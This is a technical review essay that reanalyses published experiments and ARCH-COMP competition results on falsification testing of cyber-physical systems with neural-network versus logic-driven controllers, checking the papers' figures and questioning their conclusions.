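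The method may explain some of the rarity. Li and colleagues studied cyber-physical systems in general, not only those with neural networks, and they acknowledge that they may have placed assumptions in their broad category for system abstractions that belonged in narrower ones.

Where papers do state an assumption about the network, it is often a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Such a bound would also help testers. The three-neuron fuel controller from the toy example has a narrow dip between throttle openings of 20 and 24. If a tester knows that the robustness value never changes by more than 10 per percentage point of throttle, a score of 2.9 rules out a violation within 0.29 points on either side, so samples at 20 and 24 leave most of the interval between them unchecked. In a real closed loop, the bound would have to cover the plant as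 well as the network, and it could become too loose to be useful as the effects of one action carry over into the next.

### An early test on both kinds

The 2026 block counts involved no testing tool, so their implications for testing are inferences. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) did run a testing tool in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They took eight systems, each with a traditional and a deep reinforcement learning (DRL) version, and first compared the complete models, including the plants. The DRL version had more blocks in six of the eight systems, and the average rose from 289 to 349, or about 21%. (The abstract reports a 25.7% increase in "core functionality" blocks, but the paper's own averages of 116.5 and 141.5 also give about 21%.) Replacing model predictive control in the lane-keeping system cut the total from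 604 blocks to 210. This is weak evidence about whether the new controller is easier to test, because a neural network can grow without adding blocks to the diagram.

The DRL models had 2.5 more logic blocks on average, which Yusuf and Gaaloul took as a sign of more complex decision-making. The extra blocks may simply come from the standard wrapper, which they described later. Both versions had about the same number of limit blocks, which fits the later finding that five of the eight traditional controllers used MPC.

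The test used the falsification tool S-TaLiRo, with simulated annealing as the search algorithm, on three of the systems: a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. The neural versions used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The three systems have eight requirements in total, and each requirement got 30 attempts of up to 300 iterations. S-TaLiRo found violations in an average of 26.25 of the 30 attempts on the traditional controllers (a falsification rate of 88%) and 18.25 on the neural ones (61%).

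It would be easy to read these averages as a search that became somewhat less reliable on every requirement, but the totals point to a different pattern. According to the paper's text, S-TaLiRo falsified seven of the eight requirements on the traditional controllers and five on the neural ones. An average of 26.25 over eight requirements means 210 successful attempts, exactly seven times 30, so the tool must have succeeded on every attempt for all seven. An average of 18.25 means 146 successes. The paper reports 26 for the steam condenser with DDPG, which leaves 120 for the other four, or exactly 30 each. At least two requirements therefore went from a violation on every attempt to none at all when a network replaced the traditional controller. (The paper's table gives eight and six falsified requirements instead, but the text's figures fit the averages so neatly that they are probably the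 right ones.)

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that verification methods need to adapt to AI-enabled systems. But where the search found no failures, their results don't show whether it missed them or the networks had none.

Yusuf and Gaaloul looked more closely at the steam condenser, using networks trained with four DRL algorithms. The requirement is that the pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. S-TaLiRo found a violation with the traditional controller in all 30 attempts, taking 0.2 seconds on average. With each of the four neural controllers, it found one in 24 to 29 attempts (at least 80%) and took 59 to 86 seconds, roughly 300 to 430 times as long. The 0.2-second searches probably needed very few simulations, which suggests that almost any input makes the traditional controller fail. The times may also differ because each simulation takes longer with a network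 in the loop. Yusuf and Gaaloul don't report simulation counts, which would separate the two effects.

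## The same plants tested with logic-driven and neural controllers

The fuel controller, wind turbine and steam condenser also appear in a larger experiment, which later papers cite as evidence that falsification works poorly on neural controllers. Song and colleagues took nine Simulink plants with their original controllers and trained DRL networks as replacements. They ran the same four searches on every version. Eight of the nine original controllers were falsified by at least one search, but only 11 of the 23 networks were. This could be because the searches are worse at finding failures in networks or because the networks fail less.

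### The experiment

Three of the plants are driving systems (cruise control, lane keeping and parking). The others are a chemical reactor, a landing rocket, an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. The driving systems, the reactor and the rocket came with MPC. The other four came with PID or a similar controller, which in two cases was combined with another component, such as the wind turbine's lookup table. Song and colleagues took the models from MathWorks toolboxes and the research literature. The models range from 56 blocks for the condenser to 919 for the water tank.

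The researchers tried several training algorithms, agent configurations and reward functions for the networks, and kept the best variants. Each plant had one to four networks, each named after the algorithm that trained it: DDPG, TD3, PPO, A2C or SAC.

Each search tried to violate the plant's "hard safety" requirement, which always requires a quantity to stay within its limit throughout an interval. For example, the lane-keeping car must stay within 0.85 of the lane's centre line for 15 seconds, and the engine's air-to-fuel ratio must stay within 20% of its target for 30 seconds. Two of the searches came from Breach, namely CMA-ES and a "global" version of Nelder-Mead, which doesn't depend on a single starting point. The other two, simulated annealing and SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart), a relative of Bayesian optimisation, came from S-TaLiRo. Each search had 30 attempts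 per controller and up to 300 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many attempts succeeded in some of the most informative cases.

| Plant and controller | Nelder-Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel control, original | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, PPO network | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, DDPG network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
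| Chemical reactor, original | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor, each of three networks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, each of two networks | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cruise control, original | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 network | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind turbine, original | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Wind turbine, each of two networks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

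The parking networks and the rocket's only network failed on the first simulation, while 12 networks survived all 120 attempts to falsify them. Ten of these 12 are all the networks for four plants (the reactor, the condenser, the wind turbine and the water tank). On each of those plants, at least three of the four searches falsified the original controller in most of their attempts. The other two are the DDPG networks for fuel control and lane keeping.

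A search limited to 300 simulations can take much longer with one controller than with another. In lane keeping, a simulation took about 8.5 seconds with the MPC controller and about one second with the PPO network, going by the average times and simulation counts. Running all 300 would therefore take about 42 minutes with MPC and five with the network. A tester who replaces MPC with a network may have time for a much larger search, although in cruise control the networks were slightly slower to simulate than the MPC controller.

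### What Song and colleagues concluded

Song and colleagues concluded that falsification "fails to handle several AI-enabled CPS" (cyber-physical systems) and that the field needs testing methods designed for AI controllers. They argue that this is because AI controllers have a specific structure and a "unique decision logic", quite different from those of traditional controllers. On the project website's results page for research question 2 (*RQ2*), they attribute failed searches partly to the choice of search algorithm and partly to AI controllers having more local minima or non-differentiable points, which make the search harder.

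These explanations may be right, but Song and colleagues didn't test either of them. They reported falsification rates, running times and simulation counts. They didn't map how the robustness value changes with the input, count local minima, or compare any property of a network's structure with how often the searches succeeded. Non-differentiable points are also unlikely to explain the results of at least three of the four searches, because Nelder-Mead, CMA-ES and simulated annealing don't use gradients.

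On the same page, the paper also gives the less alarming explanation that the neural controllers may perform well. It treats the failure to falsify the reactor networks as evidence of this "to a certain extent", and says that the condenser's networks outperform its PID controller.

Later papers are much less cautious. The original paper says that falsification "may not work effectively" on AI-enabled systems. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the claim that traditional falsification "is ineffective" on them because it easily gets stuck in a local optimum. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes an evaluation with two existing tools, apparently the original paper's evaluation, as showing that the tools need improvement, and gives this as the reason for building a new one. Both papers introduce new falsification tools, which the stronger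 reading helps justify.

### Networks that were further from failing

Before running any searches, Song and colleagues had simulated each controller on 100 random inputs. One of the things they recorded was the largest error in each run, averaged over the 100 runs. For several plants, this is the robustness value in another form. The reactor's requirement is that the error stays within 0.5 from second 25 to second 30, so a run's robustness value is

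$$\rho = \min_{t \in [25,30]} \big(0.5 - |error(t)|\big) = 0.5 - \max_{t \in [25,30]} |error(t)|$$

If a controller's largest error averages 0.1 over the random runs, its average robustness value is 0.4. The same relationship holds for the condenser, the water tank and fuel control, with limits of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2.

Song and colleagues report good results on largest error for DRL controllers in all four of these plants, and they don't list any of the four among the plants where the original controller did at least decently. This means that in these plants, a search typically had to push the network further than the original to make it fail. Nine of the 12 unfalsified networks belong to these four plants, so a serious explanation for most of the unfalsified networks is that they are simply better than the originals. They may still fail rarely, since a good average over random inputs doesn't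 rule that out (the three-neuron fuel controller in the earlier toy example has a fairly good average too).

It is even more plausible for the condenser and the water tank, where the PID controllers broke the hard safety requirement on random inputs. Their output oscillated, and a momentary overshoot was enough to cross the limit. The networks' signals were steady and did not overshoot. Five of the 12 unfalsified networks control these two plants.

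Training also probably gives the networks an advantage on these particular requirements. The reward for the fuel-control networks, for example, penalised deviations above a threshold, so training repeatedly adjusted the controller to reduce roughly the quantity that the falsifier would later try to push over its limit. The original controllers came from toolbox demonstrations and research papers, and nobody seems to have retuned them for the requirements in the experiment. A fairer comparison would let an engineer tune the PID gains against the same reward before running the searches.

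The wind turbine needs a different explanation. According to Song and colleagues, its networks did worse than the original controller on hard safety in random simulation. Yet none of the four searches falsified either network, while three of them falsified the original in at least 20 of 30 attempts. Four searches, each running 9,000 simulations per network, should be able to find violations that turned up in 100 random simulations, so the two experiments probably differed in some way, perhaps in the networks or safety limits they used. The network also replaces only part of the original controller. It controls the generator's torque, while the original PID controller still sets the blade pitch, which the requirement limits.

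### Failures that some searches missed

The fuel controller provides much better evidence for Song and colleagues' conclusion, because here the failures certainly exist. Nelder-Mead falsified the PPO network in all 30 attempts, after about seven simulations on average. Simulated annealing and SOAR each ran 9,000 simulations on the same network and found no failures. The results reversed on the original controller, where S-TaLiRo's two searches had 20 successes and Breach's had none. An engineer who chose SOAR because it worked best on the original controller, and kept it for the PPO network, would have been badly misled.

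This suggests a better test of whether a search transfers. Song and colleagues call a controller "falsifiable" if at least one search falsified it, so we can count how many of the eight falsifiable originals and 11 falsifiable networks each search falsified at least once. This leaves out any failures that all four searches missed, but it doesn't count safe networks against the searches.

| Search | Originals found, of 8 | Networks found, of 11 | Successful attempts, all 9 originals | Successful attempts, all 23 networks |
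|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead (Breach) | 7 | 11 | 63% | 39% |
| CMA-ES (Breach) | 6 | 10 | 55% | 31% |
| Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | 8 | 8 | 59% | 26% |
| SOAR (S-TaLiRo) | 7 | 6 | 63% | 26% |

The first two columns show that Breach's searches found a larger share of the falsifiable networks than of the falsifiable originals, while S-TaLiRo's found a smaller share. In the last two columns, all four searches look much worse on networks. Among falsifiable controllers, excluding the four that failed on the first simulation and that any search would have caught, Breach succeeded in 62% of attempts on originals and 63% on networks, while S-TaLiRo's success rate fell from 64% to 38%.

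I would not read much into the exact percentages, since the eight remaining networks control only three plants, but the pattern is hard to explain by network structure alone. Breach's two searches, Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES, are quite different algorithms, and so are S-TaLiRo's, simulated annealing and SOAR. Yet on three networks (PPO and A2C for fuel control, TD3 for cruise control), both of Breach's searches succeeded at least four times and neither of S-TaLiRo's ever did. This suggests that the cause is something the searches within each tool share, such as how the tool builds the input signal or where it starts. Song and colleagues mention that the tools "apply different tricks to improve the performance", but don't say how many control points each one used. Seven simulations are too few for the scores to guide Nelder-Mead much, so its successes on the PPO network probably came from its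 starting points, which may have included extreme inputs, as in Breach's competition set-up.

Running all four algorithms with the same control points and starting inputs would separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of the tool. The experiment also lacks a random-sampling baseline with the same budget. If a guided search beats random sampling on the original controllers but not on the networks, the scores are less useful for the networks. Without that baseline, a low falsification rate could equally mean that failures are rare.

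The simulation counts provide some indirect evidence of local minima. CMA-ES falsified the PPO fuel-control network in 10 of 30 attempts, and the successful attempts took 29 simulations on average. If every simulation had the same small chance of success, successful attempts would take about 140 simulations on average at that success rate. So CMA-ES either found the violation early or got stuck elsewhere, as one would expect with a local minimum.

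On cruise control, CMA-ES falsified both the original controller and the TD3 network in 16 of 30 attempts, so the two can be compared directly. Successful attempts took an average of 102 simulations on the original and 31 on the network. If every simulation had the same chance of success, the average would be about 130. The search therefore seems to have got stuck more often on the network. But it can apparently get stuck on logic-driven controllers too, since the rocket's original controller was also falsified in 16 attempts, which took an average of 78 simulations.

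Getting more evidence would take little work. According to the project's *Replication Package* page, the released files include the trained networks and test scripts that save a robustness value for each of the 30 attempts. If the failed attempts on a network all end at about the same positive value, they may have reached the true minimum, but if the values differ widely, most of the attempts got stuck before reaching it.

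Song and colleagues also found that no algorithm was best everywhere, since each of the four searches had at least one falsifiable controller that it never falsified. They write that this "proves" the no-free-lunch theorem, but results on 32 controllers can't prove a theorem about all possible functions. These complete misses occurred on original controllers as well as networks. Nelder-Mead's only one was the original fuel controller. CMA-ES also missed that controller and the original wind-turbine controller, and SOAR missed the original cruise controller. Only simulated annealing had all of its complete misses on networks. These results are a reason to run more than one search on either kind of controller.

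### An exclusion rule that the results contradict

Song and colleagues say that they ran falsification only on systems that never violated hard safety in the 100 random simulations, so that the searches would have hard cases to work on. But their falsification results include the PID controllers of the condenser and the water tank, which they report violated hard safety in random simulation, and the DDPG parking network, which they say doesn't conform to the hard safety requirement. In falsification, the condenser's controller failed on the first simulation in every attempt, and the parking network failed immediately. Later in the paper, they justify the choice of requirement by saying that "most" of the systems don't violate it, which is probably closer to what they did.

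Easy cases inflate falsification rates on both sides, but they don't explain the gap. Without the two PID controllers and the three networks that failed on the first simulation, the searches falsified six of seven original controllers (86%) and eight of 20 networks (40%), compared with 89% and 48% before, so the gap grows slightly. The networks also vary widely. Some failed on the first simulation, while others withstood 36,000, so their average falsification rate is a poor guide to neural controllers in general.

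### Controllers that combine both kinds

Song and colleagues also built hybrid controllers for four of the plants and ran the same searches on them. They combined two controllers in three ways: averaging their outputs, choosing between them at random (every 0.1 seconds or every second), and switching according to the situation, for example by handing control to whichever controller recovers better once the error exceeds a threshold. The numbers below are successful attempts out of 120 across all four searches.

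| Plant | Average | Random, every 0.1 s | Random, every 1 s | Situation-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fuel control | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | 1 | 0 | 90 | 25 |
| Water tank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching randomly between the two controllers every second worked very badly for fuel control and the reactor, but switching every 0.1 seconds caused no failures in either. Song and colleagues attribute the problem with slower switching to inconsistent control logic. Plausibly, the plant responds too slowly to follow switches every 0.1 seconds, so it effectively receives the average of the two commands, and averaging was safe or nearly safe in both plants. A full second would give one controller time to move the plant into a state that the other handles badly. That would be a failure of the closed loop, which testing the two controllers separately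 might not reveal.

Random switching also complicates falsification. Unless the tester fixes the sequence of random choices, the same input can pass in one run and fail in the next. The search is then guided by noisy scores, and an engineer may be unable to reproduce the counterexample.

In fuel control, where the controller switches between the original control law and a network, Breach's searches had all 59 successes (29 with Nelder-Mead and 30 with CMA-ES) and S-TaLiRo's had none. This is the same split as on the PPO and A2C networks, and another hint that the tools' set-ups matter.

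Song and colleagues recommend situation-dependent switching and say that it did best in most cases, but they base this largely on measures such as average error. In falsification on the cruise control and reactor plants, it did worse than averaging, and on the other two plants it did the same. Switching also puts an explicit branch back into the controller, with a threshold that reviewers can see and testers can target.

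### Robot arms in a physics simulator

*Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of eight robot-arm tasks with DRL controllers trained for them. Jiayang Song and Lei Ma worked on both this benchmark and the earlier Simulink experiment. Simulink models use equations that an engineer writes out, whereas Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robotics simulator, computes contacts and collisions with a physics engine. The paper also presents a falsification framework for such physics-based simulators. The benchmark has no logic-driven controllers, so researchers can use it to test whether older search methods find failures in networks, but not whether they do so less often than in logic-driven controllers.

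Only two of the five training algorithms, PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), produced working controllers. According to the benchmark's own *RQ2* page, controllers trained with either one completed most tasks in more than 90 of 100 random trials. The lowest success rates were 85% and 89%, both for PPO. Random noise added to the arm's commands lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points on most tasks.

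The falsification test again used 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations, with random sampling, Nelder-Mead and dual annealing (a variant of simulated annealing) as the search methods. Each search chooses the initial configuration, such as where the objects are, rather than a signal over time, and the controller then acts for 300 time steps. Dual annealing did best overall, although random sampling had one more success on two of the tasks with the TRPO controller. Nelder-Mead did poorly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck because the robustness value has many local optima, but they didn't measure this either.

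A controller that completes 90% of random trials fails from about one in ten initial configurations. If the falsification requirement is about as strict as the criterion for success, the chance that 300 random draws miss every failure is $0.9^{300}$, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Random sampling is enough on such a task, and an unsuccessful Nelder-Mead search means only that the search stayed in a part of the space without failures. Dual annealing had a clear advantage on some tasks, so the requirement there may have been harder to violate, or dual annealing may have found failures faster.

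Nelder-Mead performed poorly in the robotics experiment but was the only search to falsify all 11 falsifiable networks in the Simulink experiment. The two experiments used different versions of it. The robotics framework uses the version from SciPy, a general-purpose Python library. That version improves a single small cluster of points, while the Breach version used in the Simulink experiment also explores the wider space. Falsification results for Nelder-Mead on neural controllers therefore depend heavily on how the implementation chooses its starting points.

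### The steam condenser with a narrower limit

Yusuf and Gaaloul's 2025 test came closest to replicating the Simulink experiment. It ran one of the same searches, S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing, on three of the same plants with the same budget. The two experiments agree on the condenser's original controller, down to the average time of 0.2 seconds. According to Song and colleagues' simulation counts, this was the time for a single simulation, which confirms that almost any input makes that controller fail.

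The experiments on the condenser's networks gave opposite results. Simulated annealing never falsified any of Song and colleagues' three networks, but it falsified each of Yusuf and Gaaloul's four in at least 80% of attempts. Both requirements covered the same five seconds, but Song and colleagues allowed the pressure to be up to 0.5 above or below its target, a band twice as wide as Yusuf and Gaaloul's. The networks may also have differed, since two research groups can train quite different controllers with the same algorithm.

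If the narrower band explains most of the difference, the search could find failures in the condenser's networks, and Song and colleagues' networks survived because their band left them more margin. One could check this by rerunning the released networks with the band narrowed in steps from 1.0 to 0.5 and recording where the falsification rate starts to rise. A gradual rise, with more simulations needed at the wider bands, would suggest that the scores guide the search towards failures in a network.

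## Results from the yearly falsification competition

The yearly falsification competition, ARCH-COMP, has its own steam condenser benchmark with a neural controller and the same pressure requirement as in Yusuf and Gaaloul's test. None of the five tools run on this benchmark in 2026 found a violation. The competition's other neural controller, which levitates a magnet, is so easy to falsify that random sampling succeeded in every attempt. Two benchmarks are too few to show how well falsification works on neural networks, but the results since 2019 help explain why a search on one succeeds or fails.

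### Rules and benchmarks

Eight tools took part in 2026, and Khandait and colleagues also report results for random sampling. For each requirement, teams make ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each on their own machines. They submit the inputs that caused violations, and an independent checker simulates them again. The competition has two input formats. In the free format, each team decides how to build its signals, within limits such as a minimum time between jumps. In the fixed format, the rules set the number of constant pieces in each signal.

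The tools use very different methods. ARIsTEO and FlexiFal search a surrogate of the system that takes less computation to run. ATheNA adds a hand-written score to the robustness value, and ForeSee searches over parts of the requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry uses Bayesian optimisation. FalCAuN learns an automaton that approximates the system and enters only the free format. The newcomers are CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro, which uses a language model.

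In the magnet benchmark (NN), a neural network holds a magnet at a reference position $Ref$ above an electromagnet. The tester varies the reference between 1 and 3. The requirement is

$$\Box_{[1,37]}\Big(|Pos-Ref| > \alpha+\beta|Ref| \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,2]}\Box_{[0,1]}\,\big(|Pos-Ref| < \alpha+\beta|Ref|\big)\Big)$$

with $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.03$. Whenever the magnet is outside the tolerance, it must, within two seconds, begin a full second inside it. At a reference of 2, the tolerance is 0.065. A harder version sets $\beta$ to 0.04, which widens the tolerance to 0.085 and so makes violations rarer. Another version, NNx, keeps the reference near 2 and combines three conditions on the magnet's first three seconds.

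The condenser benchmark (SC) uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. The tester can vary the input only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

The logic-driven benchmarks include the automatic transmission (AT), the fuel controller (AFC), the F-16's collision avoidance and a line of five cars (CC). In CC, the tester drives the first car and the others follow using a fixed algorithm. AT1 requires the car's speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. CC4 requires that, within 30 seconds after every moment in the first 65 seconds, the last two cars begin a five-second stretch in which they stay at least 8 apart.

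The benchmarks differ in the size of the search as well as in the controller. In the fixed format, the magnet's input is three numbers, one for each constant piece. The condenser's is 20, and the line of cars has 20 pieces each for throttle and brake. A high falsification rate on the magnet may therefore be due more to the small search than to the network.

### The fixed-format results

The table shows successful attempts out of ten for all the neural requirements and the most informative logic-driven ones. A dash means the report has no result.

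| Requirement | Controller | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | Neural | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| NN, β = 0.04 | Neural | – | 4 | 1 | – | – | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| NNx | Neural | 8 | 10 | 10 | – | – | 0 | – | 10 |
| SC | Neural | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| AT1 | Logic-driven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 8 | 10 | 5 |
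| AFC27 | Logic-driven | 0 | 10 | 9 | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AFC33 | Logic-driven | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 10 | 10 | – | 0 |
| CC2 | Logic-driven | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| CC4 | Logic-driven | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | – | 8 | – | 1 |

Random sampling needed 277 simulations on average to falsify NN, which suggests that about 0.36% of inputs violate the requirement. At that rate, an attempt succeeds more than 99% of the time with 1,500 simulations, but only about two times in three with 300, the limit that Song and colleagues used. The guided searches averaged between 53 and 158 simulations. With only ten attempts, the random average could easily be off by a third, so the slower guided tools may not have beaten random sampling, but ATheNA (53) and Ψ-TaLiRo (76) probably did. ATheNA's team helped its search by writing a score for each requirement by "reverse-engineering the model", and for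 NN that score made up 80% of the total.

In the free format, random sampling needed 39 simulations on average, fewer than any of the guided searches that succeeded every time. ForeSee needed 73, ATheNA 198 and Ψ-TaLiRo 367, while ARIsTEO succeeded in only three attempts. The comparison is imperfect because each team chose its own signals and Ψ-TaLiRo spreads one budget of 1,500 simulations over all the requirements of a benchmark. Still, an engineer who saw only these numbers might conclude that robustness values are a poor guide on neural controllers.

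Guided searches also lose to random sampling on some logic-driven benchmarks, so a loss on a neural-network benchmark doesn't show that the network is the cause. ForeSee never falsified NNx, where random sampling succeeded eight times, but it also never falsified the logic-driven CC2, which random sampling falsified after about 12 simulations. On AT6b, a transmission requirement that mixes engine speed and car speed, random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts, Ψ-TaLiRo in six and ARIsTEO in four.

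The choice of signal shape also affects results for both kinds of controller. Ψ-TaLiRo draws smooth curves through its control points in the free format and uses constant pieces in the fixed one. On the neural-network requirement NNx, it had no successes in the free format and ten in the fixed one. The results were the same on AT51, a gear-change requirement of the logic-driven transmission.

Raising $\beta$ to 0.04 gives a much better test of the tools. GLLMPro found violations in all ten attempts, so violations exist, and Ψ-TaLiRo, which found none, missed them. In the free format, ForeSee found violations nine times, while ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo never did. The network is the same in both versions, but a change of 0.02 in the tolerance at a reference of 2 turned a benchmark that every participating tool solved in the fixed format into one that most tools often failed.

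Many of the logic-driven requirements are so easy to falsify that they don't distinguish between the tools. Random sampling falsified 14 of 20 in every fixed-format attempt. The 20 include a pacemaker requirement but not the F-16, for which random sampling has no result. Random sampling never falsified AT1, AFC27, AFC33 or CC4. For AT1, the size of the search space is enough to explain this. Four throttle values and four brake values determine the first 20 seconds. If each had to lie in the most favourable fifth of its range, a random input would succeed about once in 390,000 draws.

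The result is stranger for AFC33, which limits the error in the air-to-fuel ratio while the fuel controller is in power mode. ForeSee violated it on the first simulation in all ten attempts, and the checker confirmed every violation, yet random sampling found none. ForeSee is built on Breach, and the three tools that failed (ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo) all come from the S-TaLiRo family. A similar split appeared on Song and colleagues' fuel-control networks, although the controller here is logic-driven. But Breach itself failed on AFC33 in all 50 attempts in 2020, so belonging to the Breach family isn't enough to explain ForeSee's success. ForeSee's starting point or some other detail of its set-up probably matters more than its search algorithm, which had no scores to use before the first simulation.

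### A reinforcement learner and a language model as testers

CRLFal trains a neural network to find failures. At each step, the network observes the system's state and chooses the next piece of the input. Its reward measures how much the behaviour so far contributes to a violation, so it gets feedback during a simulation instead of a single score at the end. The team limited each attempt to 100 simulations, a fifteenth of the maximum. CRLFal still falsified AT1 in all ten attempts, averaging 31 simulations, and CC4 in eight, averaging 44. On AT6b, it took 53 simulations, while random sampling took 472.

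These are the best results in the competition on some of its hardest logic-driven requirements. But the report has no CRLFal results for NN or SC, so it's unclear whether the method would do equally well on neural controllers. Feedback during the simulation doesn't depend on the controller's form, so a trial on the magnet with $\beta = 0.04$ would be an obvious next step.

GLLMPro prompts OpenAI's GPT-5, a language model, with the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier tests. The model proposes up to eight new inputs at a time. The tool discards proposals that are malformed, break the rules or repeat an earlier test, and simulates the rest. GLLMPro falsified AT1 on the first simulation in all ten attempts. The prompts kept the original signal names, so the model probably just proposed full throttle and no braking, an obvious input to try on a car.

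On the magnet, GLLMPro needed 158 simulations on average for $\beta = 0.03$ and 170 for the harder $\beta = 0.04$, where it was the only tool to succeed every time. It had no shortcut comparable to flooring the accelerator, because knowing what a throttle does doesn't help with a network's weights. Its advantage also disappeared on some logic-driven requirements. On CC5, which nests several conditions on the gaps between cars, GLLMPro succeeded in seven of ten attempts after 251 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after 37.

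These benchmarks have been public for years, so they may also be in GPT-5's training data. Rerunning the tool with neutral signal names would show how much it relies on recognising the benchmarks.

### The condenser since 2019

Both neural benchmarks were already in the competition in 2019. Ernst and colleagues reported that year that S-TaLiRo falsified the condenser in all 50 attempts. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) repeated that result and added two newcomers that also succeeded every time. The budget in 2020 was 300 simulations. The table shows successful attempts, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

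| Tool and edition | Free format | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo, 2020 | 50 of 50 (62) | 0 of 50 |
| zlscheck, 2020 | 50 of 50 (2) | 0 of 50 |
| ARIsTEO, 2020 | 50 of 50 (1) | 50 of 50 (1) |
| Breach, FalStar and falsify, 2020 | 0 of 50 each | 0 of 50 each |
| ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo, 2026 | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each |
| FalCAuN, 2026 | 0 of 10 | – |

S-TaLiRo and zlscheck both used gradients on the free-format condenser. S-TaLiRo combined simulated annealing with a gradient-based local search. The zlscheck team rewrote the whole model in the programming language Zélus so that the tool could calculate how the robustness value changes with each part of the input. The tool starts from a random input and follows the gradient to lower the robustness value. It averaged two simulations, so it typically needed only one step after the random start. The team also checked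 its counterexamples on the original Simulink model and discarded any that failed this check.

zlscheck changed its input every 0.2 seconds, which gave it 175 numbers to choose. falsify, an early reinforcement learner, changed its input every 0.1 seconds and never found a violation, so short input pieces alone don't explain zlscheck's success. This is good evidence that gradients help on this network, at least in the free format, although the tools differ in other ways too.

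The fixed format limits the input to 20 pieces of 1.75 seconds each. Here zlscheck failed in all 50 attempts despite using gradients, and S-TaLiRo also failed after switching to SOAR, which doesn't use gradients. There may be no violating input with pieces that long. The strongest evidence that there is one is that ARIsTEO found a violation on the first simulation in all 50 of its 2020 attempts. But in 2026, ARIsTEO failed in all ten attempts, with a surrogate of the same structure, the same stated requirement and five times the budget. If violations were as easy to find as the 2020 result suggests, the 15,000 simulations in 2026 should have found one, so the 2020 result probably came from a difference in set-up.

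The 2026 zeros therefore reflect missed violations in the free format, but may be correct in the fixed format. FReaK, a more recent tool that searches a surrogate, also falsified the free-format condenser in all ten attempts in the 2025 edition, after 45 simulations on average, but it didn't take part in 2026. Even ATheNA's hint, which favoured large swings in the steam flow starting just before the critical five seconds, led to no violations in either format. Random sampling has no 2026 result for the condenser, so there is no baseline.

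### How far to trust the early magnet results

In 2020, both zlscheck and falsify violated the magnet benchmark's original requirement in all 50 free-format attempts, on the first simulation each time. But according to Ernst and colleagues, falsify changed its inputs every second on every benchmark except the condenser, although the magnet benchmark requires at least three seconds between changes. A reference that jumps every second leaves the magnet almost no chance to spend a full second within the tolerance, regardless of the controller.

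The result for zlscheck is puzzling for another reason. In the mode its team used for this benchmark, the first input is random, so gradients can't have contributed to a violation on the first simulation, yet random sampling needed 39 simulations in 2026. The difference might come from the shape of the input signals, the translated model or how the teams counted simulations. The zlscheck result shouldn't count as a success for gradient-based search, unlike the condenser result, where the tool usually had to take a gradient step.

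With the fixed input format, Breach falsified the magnet in all 50 attempts, with a mean and median of six simulations. Breach starts with inputs at their extreme values, and three pieces that can each be 1 or 3 give only eight combinations. The sixth one it tried evidently caused the failure. If that result still holds, a tester could find the network's failure by trying the eight inputs by hand, whereas the guided searches of 2026 took dozens of simulations. Breach's success would then be due to its starting inputs, as it probably was on Song and colleagues' PPO network for fuel control.

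All of these results predate independent checking, which the organisers introduced a year later. The *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021) says that the checks uncovered configuration errors and computational discrepancies. Checking was still incomplete in 2026, when the validator didn't confirm ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's violations on the magnet in either format and didn't support the F-16. An unconfirmed violation may still be real. For example, the validator rejected some of ARIsTEO's fuel-control inputs because the results file had rounded a throttle angle just below 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, which is forbidden. Khandait and colleagues also plan to look for bugs in the validator. For the original magnet requirement in the fixed format, the validator confirmed all the violations from ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo, so the network certainly fails that requirement.

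### Comparing controllers across plants

Average results for each kind of controller would mean very little, because no plant in the competition has both a logic-driven and a neural controller. A difference between the results for NN and AT1 could come from the plant, the requirement, the number of inputs or the network. The reports also don't describe either network as trained with deep reinforcement learning, the method used to train all the networks in Song and colleagues' experiment.

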